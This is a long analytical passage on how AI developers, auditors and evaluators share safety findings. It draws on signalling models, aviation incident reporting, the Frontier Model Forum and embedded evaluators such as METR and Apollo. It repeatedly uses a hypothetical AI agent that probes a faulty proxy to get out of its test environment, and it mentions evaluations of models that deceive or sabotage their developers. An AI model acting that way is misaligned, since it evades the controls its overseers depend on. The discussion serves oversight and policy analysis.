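The unravelling argument assumed that a company could withhold facts but not lie about them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with ones in which the receiver can't verify what the sender says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that more information gets through when the two sides' interests are closer.

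Suppose Alder's agent can safely have an amount of freedom θ, between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Only Alder knows θ. The regulator decides how much freedom to allow, y, and wants y to equal θ. Alder wants a bit more than is safe. Their losses are

regulator's loss = (y − θ)²

Alder's loss = (y − θ − b)²

where b is Alder's bias. If the regulator believed exact figures, Alder would add b to each of them, so the regulator can't take exact figures at face value.

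A vaguer report can still be honest. With b = 0.1, suppose Alder says only whether θ is above or below 0.3. The regulator then allows the average of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, Alder wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which it gets. If θ is lower, Alder prefers 0.15, and if θ is higher, it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. The regulator's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it knew nothing.

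In general, the same calculation puts the dividing line at 1/2 − 2b, which is no longer above zero once b reaches 1/4. With b = 0.3, Alder wants a freedom of 0.3 even for an agent that can't safely have any. Saying "high" would get it at least 0.5, and reporting a very low θ would get it almost nothing, so it would always say "high". The regulator therefore ignores Alder, always allows 0.5, and loses 0.083 on average.

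### How a mediator gets more by passing on less

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, add a neutral mediator to this model. Alder reports θ to the mediator in private, and the mediator recommends a level of freedom that the regulator may accept or reject. A mediator that forwarded every report unchanged would achieve nothing, since Alder could have sent the same message itself. The best mediator deliberately adds noise. For b = 0.3, their formulas give this rule:

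- if θ is below 0.133, recommend 0.30;
- if θ is above 0.133, recommend 0.567 with a probability of 86.5% and 0.30 otherwise.

The mediator recommends 0.30 a quarter of the time. In 53% of those cases the agent is in the low range, where the average θ is 0.067. In the other 47% the agent is in the high range, where the average is 0.567, and the mediator has obscured its report. The average θ across all these cases is 0.30, so the regulator does best to follow the recommendation.

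Alder does best by telling the truth, because at the dividing line it wants 0.433, which is halfway between the two recommendations. With the noise, Alder loses less by admitting that θ is in the low range. Without it, a regulator that learned this would allow only 0.067, so Alder would never admit it.

According to Goltsman and colleagues, the regulator's average loss with the best mediator is b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.070 for b = 0.3. A direct calculation gives the same figure. The uninformed regulator's average loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or 0.0833. The recommendations reduce it by their own variance, 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.5)² + 0.75 × (0.567 − 0.5)², or 0.0133. Alder's average loss falls by the same amount, so before it knows θ, it too would prefer to have a mediator.

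| Alder's bias (b) | Regulator's loss after one direct message | Regulator's loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The gain disappears at b = 1/8 because direct messages already do as well as any mediator could. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a mediator's rule is optimal if a developer whose θ is 0 gets exactly the freedom it wants, which is b. With direct messages at b = 1/8, the dividing line is 0.25 and the regulator allows 0.125 below it, so the condition holds without any noise. The same happens at 1/18, 1/32 and so on. From b = 1/2 upwards, the two sides' interests are too far apart for any mediator to help, and the loss stays at 0.083.

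These comparisons assume that Alder sends only one message. A conversation with several rounds can convey some information when the bias b is as high as about 0.35, and two rounds are as good as a mediator when b is 1/8 or less. When b is between 1/8 and 1/2, a mediator does better than any conversation of limited length.

A regulator should hesitate to copy this rule for severe dangers. The least safe agents get a recommendation of 0.30, several times what is safe for them, and the mediator has to keep this secret or developers will stop confiding in it. The rule's benefit is also modest. Reducing Alder's bias from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the regulator's loss from 0.083 to 0.031 without a mediator, and a regulator can reduce the bias by, for example, promising not to punish honest reports.

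### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known confidential scheme, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), makes such a promise. It also removes information from the reports it passes on, but it removes the reporter's identity and keeps a clear description of the danger.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. Birch and Alder are in much the same position.

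The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched its own reporting programme in May 1975, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Within a year it had handed the reports over to NASA, the space agency, which also does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines. NASA quotes the FAA as saying that this would ensure anonymity, because NASA would receive and analyse the raw reports, and so increase the flow of information. The official documents name NASA rather than just a third party outside the FAA, which helped to build trust, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA still helps to pay for the system.

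A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form online or on paper. The top strip holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without the reporter's identity, to an organisation with the authority to correct it.
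3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and pick out those that need fuller study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. They remove all identifying details and return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
5. They code and check the report, add it to a public database and destroy the original.

Analysts can phone the person who filed a report because reports are confidential but not anonymous when they arrive. On the call, they can ask why something happened, which a log may not show. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that the best way to learn why people did what they did is to ask them, and that they will generally answer if they are sure they will be protected.

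Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. Under a federal regulation, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the agency may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or criminal offences, which the programme excludes. The second protection covers a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in some other way. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if

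- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported the event to NASA within ten days.

The returned strip provides that proof, so a pilot who has just broken a rule by accident has a selfish reason to report it quickly.

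NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. One alert in 2023 led Los Angeles airport to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather, and another led the FAA to correct a chart. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, studies particular hazards and answers urgent questions from government agencies, usually within two to ten working days. NASA claimed that in its first 20 years the system handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching a reporter's confidentiality.

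### The limits of the aviation system

The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, because it can rise with more hazards, more flights or more willingness to report. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had nearly recovered by 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA took the increase as a good sign. The reports are also not a random sample, and mistakes that leave a trace are probably overrepresented, because immunity is worth most to people who expect the FAA to find out anyway.

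NASA can't make anyone report, and it can only alert those with the authority to correct the problems it learns about. It also can't easily show how much good it does, because nobody can count the accidents it prevents.

An AI version would also have difficulty offering useful immunity. The FAA can offer pilots valuable immunity because it controls their licences. Alder's tester has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear that Alder will dismiss her or sue her for breach of contract. An AI regulator can't prevent either by waiving its own penalties, so an AI scheme would also need to protect people who report from their employers.

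### What nine industries chose

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare, rail and dams. It finds that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible for them, because the two aims require opposite designs. An industry may need more than one system to do both.

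Mandatory systems usually cover serious harm and send the reports to a regulator. They can produce a lot of information. Device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Wei and Heim also cite a study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. The wording of these laws matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this gap.

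Voluntary systems are more common for near misses, which far outnumber serious accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A duty to report only serious harm would have covered almost none of them.

People tell more to an agency that can't punish them than to a regulator that can, but only the regulator can order a repair. Wei and Heim give another reason to keep reports away from regulators, which is that a regulator may not want to solicit reports that make its own oversight look poor.

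Reporters can be named, confidential or fully anonymous. Anonymity suits people who fear retaliation, but the receiver may be unable to ask them follow-up questions. When companies report under a legal duty, the receiver normally knows who they are. Confidential reports also need protection from disclosure in lawsuits. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

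Copying the aviation design doesn't guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, because the developers compete fiercely and their staff mostly lack the unions that help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. AI also causes harm in many industries, so relevant reports would come from a much wider range of people than pilots and mechanics.

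### Sharing among competitors

Companies can also send findings to a body they set up themselves. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, where members share news of cyberattacks and weaknesses in their defences. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI developers create their own centre or join the existing one for information technology.

The obvious weakness of such a centre is free-riding. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2020 report by Brundage and others, which points out that the company sharing an incident suffers the downsides, such as bad publicity, while everyone else benefits. Suppose each of five developers has one finding a year. Sharing it costs the developer $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, and saves each of the other four $30,000. If all five share, each gains $70,000. But a developer that withholds its finding while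 the other four share gains $120,000, so each has a reason to keep quiet. If they all do, nobody gains anything.

A centre could expel members that never contribute. But as in Dye's model, it couldn't tell whether a silent member was hiding a finding or had none.

The evidence that AI developers free-ride is indirect. Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 51 respondents strongly agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to the authorities and to each other, yet they knew of no major developer with a policy for reporting incidents. Free-riding would explain that gap, but so would cautious lawyers or having nowhere suitable to send reports. Railroads' reluctance to join their reporting system is similarly ambiguous, since those that left complained about its usefulness.

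Cybersecurity centres also have the advantage that their members mostly exchange news of outside attackers, so a company can pass on a warning without admitting that its own product is dangerous. An AI centre would only partly share this advantage. Reporting a jailbreak is similar to reporting an outside attack, but a company that reports its own agent leaving its test environment comes closer to admitting that its product is dangerous.

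### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Leading AI developers already have a body of this kind. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their voluntary agreement to share safety information. Six companies have taken part in the first stage: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
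- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who might attack and how;
- capabilities of concern, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or model autonomy.

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety or security, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.

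Alder's finding wouldn't fit neatly into the agreement's categories. The agent's behaviour might count as a capability of concern because it involves autonomy, but a faulty proxy isn't a flaw in a model, and there is no category for near misses. Birch would hear about the finding only if both companies were members and Alder decided to share it. The proxy's maker would hear nothing unless someone took the finding outside the group. The tester couldn't use the channel on her own, because the agreement is between companies.

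In May 2026 the Forum said that the first year had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies and helped to develop resources for addressing misuse. It gave no examples, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchange serious findings or mostly jailbreaks that will soon be public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, had said in November 2025 that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Institute also found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't among the six, systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. The Forum plans to bring in more developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

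### Antitrust and secrecy

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and regular private exchanges make it easier for them to collude. Developers could use a safety forum to learn each other's release dates, or agree to hold back a costly safeguard that none wants to adopt first. The danger depends on what they share. Birch would learn almost nothing about Alder's business from the requests that got through Alder's proxy. But a report that Alder's unreleased model can help to design a pathogen would also reveal to Birch how advanced that model is.

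The Forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and restricting how shared information may be used presumably helps. But it is hard to control how an engineer uses what she has learned. An independent intermediary can reduce this problem by passing on the flaw without the model's name, abilities or release date. Wei and Heim recommend that governments clarify the law on such exchanges in advance, which would also make it harder for a developer to use antitrust as an excuse for saying nothing.

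Confidential sharing also means that companies can know about a danger while the public doesn't. The aviation system largely avoids this because anyone can search its database, and people have done so more than 420,000 times since 2006. The Forum publishes the categories of information its members share but not the findings. It could publish summaries of the findings after the flaws are fixed, along with the number of findings shared and how long the fixes took.

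Removing names would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots file reports every month, and one misread clearance looks much like another. With six companies, a random guess would be right one time in six, and a few technical details could identify the company. The intermediary could wait until two companies reported the same fault before warning the rest. Waiting would make both Alder and Birch harder to identify, but if Birch's contractor had reported the proxy on the first day, nobody else would have heard about it for five weeks.

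## Auditors and evaluators with access to the developer

Unlike a confidential reporting body, which knows only what people choose to send it, an auditor can investigate inside the company. At Alder, an auditor could read the test environment's logs, ask the tester what she makes of them, and rerun the agent to see whether it goes back to the proxy. The auditor might notice things that nobody at Alder thought worth reporting.

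Outsiders have to take the auditor's word for most of what it finds. The developer usually chooses the auditor, often pays it, and can withdraw its access at any time.

### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that measures quality perfectly and never lies. The certifier chooses and announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal. Sellers, who know their own quality, then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri found that a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only that a seller meets a minimal standard.

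To see why, suppose that safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example, and that a developer earns $100 million more if outsiders believe its score is 1 than if they believe it is 0. Between those two points, its earnings rise in proportion to the score outsiders believe it has.

| What the certifier publishes | Fee | Share of developers that pay | Certifier's income per developer in the industry |
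|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | $25 million | 50% | $12.5 million |
| A pass for scores above 0.6 | $50 million | 40% | $20 million |
| A pass for scores above 0.02 | $50 million | 98% | $49 million |

When the certifier publishes exact scores, developers below 0.5 don't seek certification, and outsiders assume they average 0.25. A developer that scored exactly 0.5 gains $25 million from proving it, which just covers the fee. When the certifier publishes only whether a developer passed, passing is worth $50 million wherever the mark is set. If the mark is 0.6, developers that pass average 0.8 and the others 0.3. If it is 0.02, the averages are 0.51 and 0.01. Because the gain is the same at any mark, the certifier collects more in fees by picking one that almost everyone passes.

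Outsiders learn almost nothing from such a certificate. The developers lose too, because each pays $50 million to look about as safe as the average developer, as it would have without the certifier. No developer can stop paying on its own, because outsiders would assume it was one of the worst in the industry.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal all their information, but this result depends on certifiers being unable to lie. If they can distort their findings, developers who choose their own certifier may pick the most lenient one.

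### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. Roughly half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

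- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool;
- they sent independent technicians to measure some of the same emissions again;
- in the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited then cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

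The plants presumably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them and now had a better idea of which ones to punish. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced them all together. It also concerned a quantity that a second technician could remeasure. An evaluator can likewise repeat a jailbreak, but has no instrument for measuring how likely a model is to turn against its developer.

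AI evaluators work under only some of these conditions. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (KSL) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its work, though developers give it free access to their models. Nobody assigns evaluators at random, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. Experts told Reuters that this is a threat to independence (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express).

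### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as verifying the company's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to information that the company does not publish, such as training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

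The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How well the company manages its risks as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
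| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and checks across the company's systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | As little as possible of what the company says | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 audit of Alder's model would probably miss the event at the proxy, because it happened in the company's test environment and has little bearing on the product that customers use. At level 2, the auditor might ask for records of unexpected behaviour, but if the tester had filed her note under "server settings", Alder could hand over every record it thought relevant and still leave that one out. The auditor could be confident that Alder hadn't deleted the log only at the highest level.

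Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a developer can alter a model or its software within days of the auditor's visit. They would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They propose standard terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a body modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms to audit the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would gain from a rule that requires audits. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can yet achieve two of the paper's four levels.

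### What evaluators agreed to in 2026

Developers have let outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. In 2026, some developers began offering to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company on 12 September to hosting a team of them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

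The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic said the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control of their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies had reason to worry about leaks, because people working inside one developer could carry its methods to another.

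On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. METR may publish what it finds about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it has a redaction right (a contractual power to remove passages from an outside assessor's published report) for a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

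This is the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* places the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Accenture's evaluators come from its AI business, Faculty, and the details of their access were still unsettled in October. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it.

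OpenAI had already run a trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its systems for monitoring agents. CNA reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently.

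On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months there with a team of six. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope.
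- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they compute, will help to monitor training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

The table sets these arrangements side by side. A blank cell means that the term is unclear or unsettled.

| Arrangement | Access | Who pays the evaluator | Who may publish | What the developer may redact | May the evaluator describe the redactions? |
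|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | | The evaluator, with Anthropic's approval | Anything, in effect | |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | | The evaluator, without approval | Some passages | Yes, and may dispute them |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | Nobody: METR takes no fee | METR, without approval | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, and may dispute them |
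| Anthropic and Accenture | | Anthropic | Anthropic may approve reports from new evaluators | | |
| OpenAI's summer pilot (METR and Redwood) | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | METR takes no fee | The evaluators, but only a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, records and staff | | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions |
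| OpenAI and METR | Records and versions of the model from one training run | METR takes no fee | | Confidential information, by OpenAI's usual practice | Major ones, by OpenAI's usual practice |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, tests and results | | Transluce, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | | |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | | Goodfire, for some findings | | |

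ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites come from the announcements. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of embedding evaluators.

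Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also makes soft information hard to publish. If Alder had the same rule, its auditor could publish the proxy log, but not the tester's impression that the agent was looking for a way out, unless Alder's managers endorsed it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that there was something to confirm.

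### What a redaction tells the reader

When a developer stays silent, outsiders often can't tell whether it has anything to hide. Letting the evaluator mention redactions removes that doubt. The pilot at OpenAI did not give readers this information, which is why METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

A reader may know that evidence is missing without knowing why. Suppose 60% of the evidence an evaluator collects would help the developer's rivals, 20% would embarrass the developer, and the two properties are unrelated. A developer that removes everything in either group removes 68% of the evidence. Of the removed evidence, 12% is only embarrassing, 18% is both embarrassing and useful to rivals, and the rest is only useful to rivals. A reader who sees a gap should therefore estimate about a 30% chance that the missing evidence is embarrassing, compared with 20% for evidence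 in general.

An evaluator who is free to call a redaction unjustified can expose the 12%. The 18% is harder to expose because the developer has a legitimate reason to remove evidence that rivals could use. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that information the labs regard as vital intellectual property is often relevant to judging a model's risks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a large-scale example from November. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI development, which affects how long everyone has to prepare for more dangerous models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance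 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it could still be right. Outsiders can't judge how much of the removed evidence fits it, but METR can, and its contract allowed it to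 describe what was missing.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because the science of judging whether people could lose control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on a verdict. Researchers at one developer learn about another's safety practices mainly from what it publishes, and more detail would let them copy what works. Outside scientists could form their own view, and readers could tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to the developer, since either can write that the risk is low.

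In Lizzeri's terms, an evaluator that publishes only its verdict resembles the certifier with the low pass mark, even if it has better reasons. METR partly avoided this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer (METR, 2026). METR read the unredacted report and commented on what the public version left out. Readers still had to trust METR, but only about the omitted material.

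### Small teams and friendly evaluators

The six-person METR team can read only a small part of what Anthropic produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects keeping up to take most of the team's capacity. He compares the scheme unfavourably with bank supervision, which Anthropic used as its model. Large banks host teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

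A small team that reads only a sample of a developer's logs can find a widespread tendency but will usually overlook a single near miss like Alder's, unless someone points it out. Suppose the team reads a random 2% of the logs. If 100 of the developer's logs show an agent looking for a way out, the team has an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only one log shows it, the chance is 2%. AI tools can read the rest, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who relied heavily on such tools, warned that the tools' judgement was much worse than a human researcher's.

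Talking to staff is the obvious remedy, since Alder's tester could direct an auditor to the right log in a minute. Anthropic's arrangement with METR allows such conversations. Under Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI, OpenAI decides which staff the assessors meet. Employees may also hesitate to volunteer much after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information shared in an outside collaboration.

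The more serious objection is that evaluators may be too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove an examiner who annoys it.

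METR's conduct so far gives some reassurance. On the same day as its assessment, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL quotes METR's view that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR published this criticism weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. One case can't rule out subtler pressure, such as pressure on what an evaluator investigates, and outsiders can learn nothing from it about evaluators that depend on the developer's fees or approval.

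Being paid does not necessarily make an evaluator dishonest. A large consultancy can withstand losing one client and has a reputation with others to protect. But the auditors in Gujarat also had reputations to protect, and most of the plants they passed should have failed.

### What evaluators cannot compare

An evaluator who worked at both Alder and Birch could have matched their two sightings in an afternoon, but precautions against leaks make this difficult. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Infobae reports that enforceable agreements separate METR's team at Anthropic from the rest of METR. METR's people at Anthropic and at OpenAI could therefore see the same fault and be unable to tell each other.

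Developers have reason to be cautious about sharing secrets with auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May looked for weaknesses in its systems and tried unsuccessfully to access internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both events as near misses. An organisation that held the secrets of several developers would be a more attractive target than any one of its clients.

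METR has tested a way to compare developers while keeping each one's confidential information separate. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. After the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all of them. METR assessed companies rather than single products, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals.

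This lets one group of people see information from several companies, which could give Alder and Birch what they lack. It also gives each company a say over what the public learns, and with a report only every few months, warnings about a faulty proxy would reach people slowly. A separate duty to warn affected companies about shared flaws, without naming the developer, would be faster.

### From the auditor to the regulator

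All these agreements are between a company and its evaluator, and most lead to a published report. A regulator reads the same redacted report as everyone else, even if it could keep the redacted evidence from the company's rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text.

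The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators some access to independent evaluators' reports. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For their most capable models, they send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, and include any available reports from independent evaluators as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluator's report therefore reaches the AI Office through the developer, and the evaluator has no duty to send anything itself.

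Two California bills from 2025 proposed to regulate auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. These bodies would have reported to the state mainly in aggregate, which might reveal a trend but not which company had the faulty proxy. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report auditor misconduct. That addresses the problem seen in Gujarat, where auditors had little to fear from passing a polluting plant, more than it helps get findings to a regulator.

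The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes the accord's auditor clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to have its safety controls independently assessed. Neither description mentions giving the results to the government.

US securities law shows what a stronger duty could look like. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act deals with an accountant who comes across signs of an illegal act while auditing a listed company:

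1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act has probably occurred.
2. If so, it tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management fails to deal with it, and the auditor expects this to change its audit opinion or make it resign, the auditor reports to the full board.
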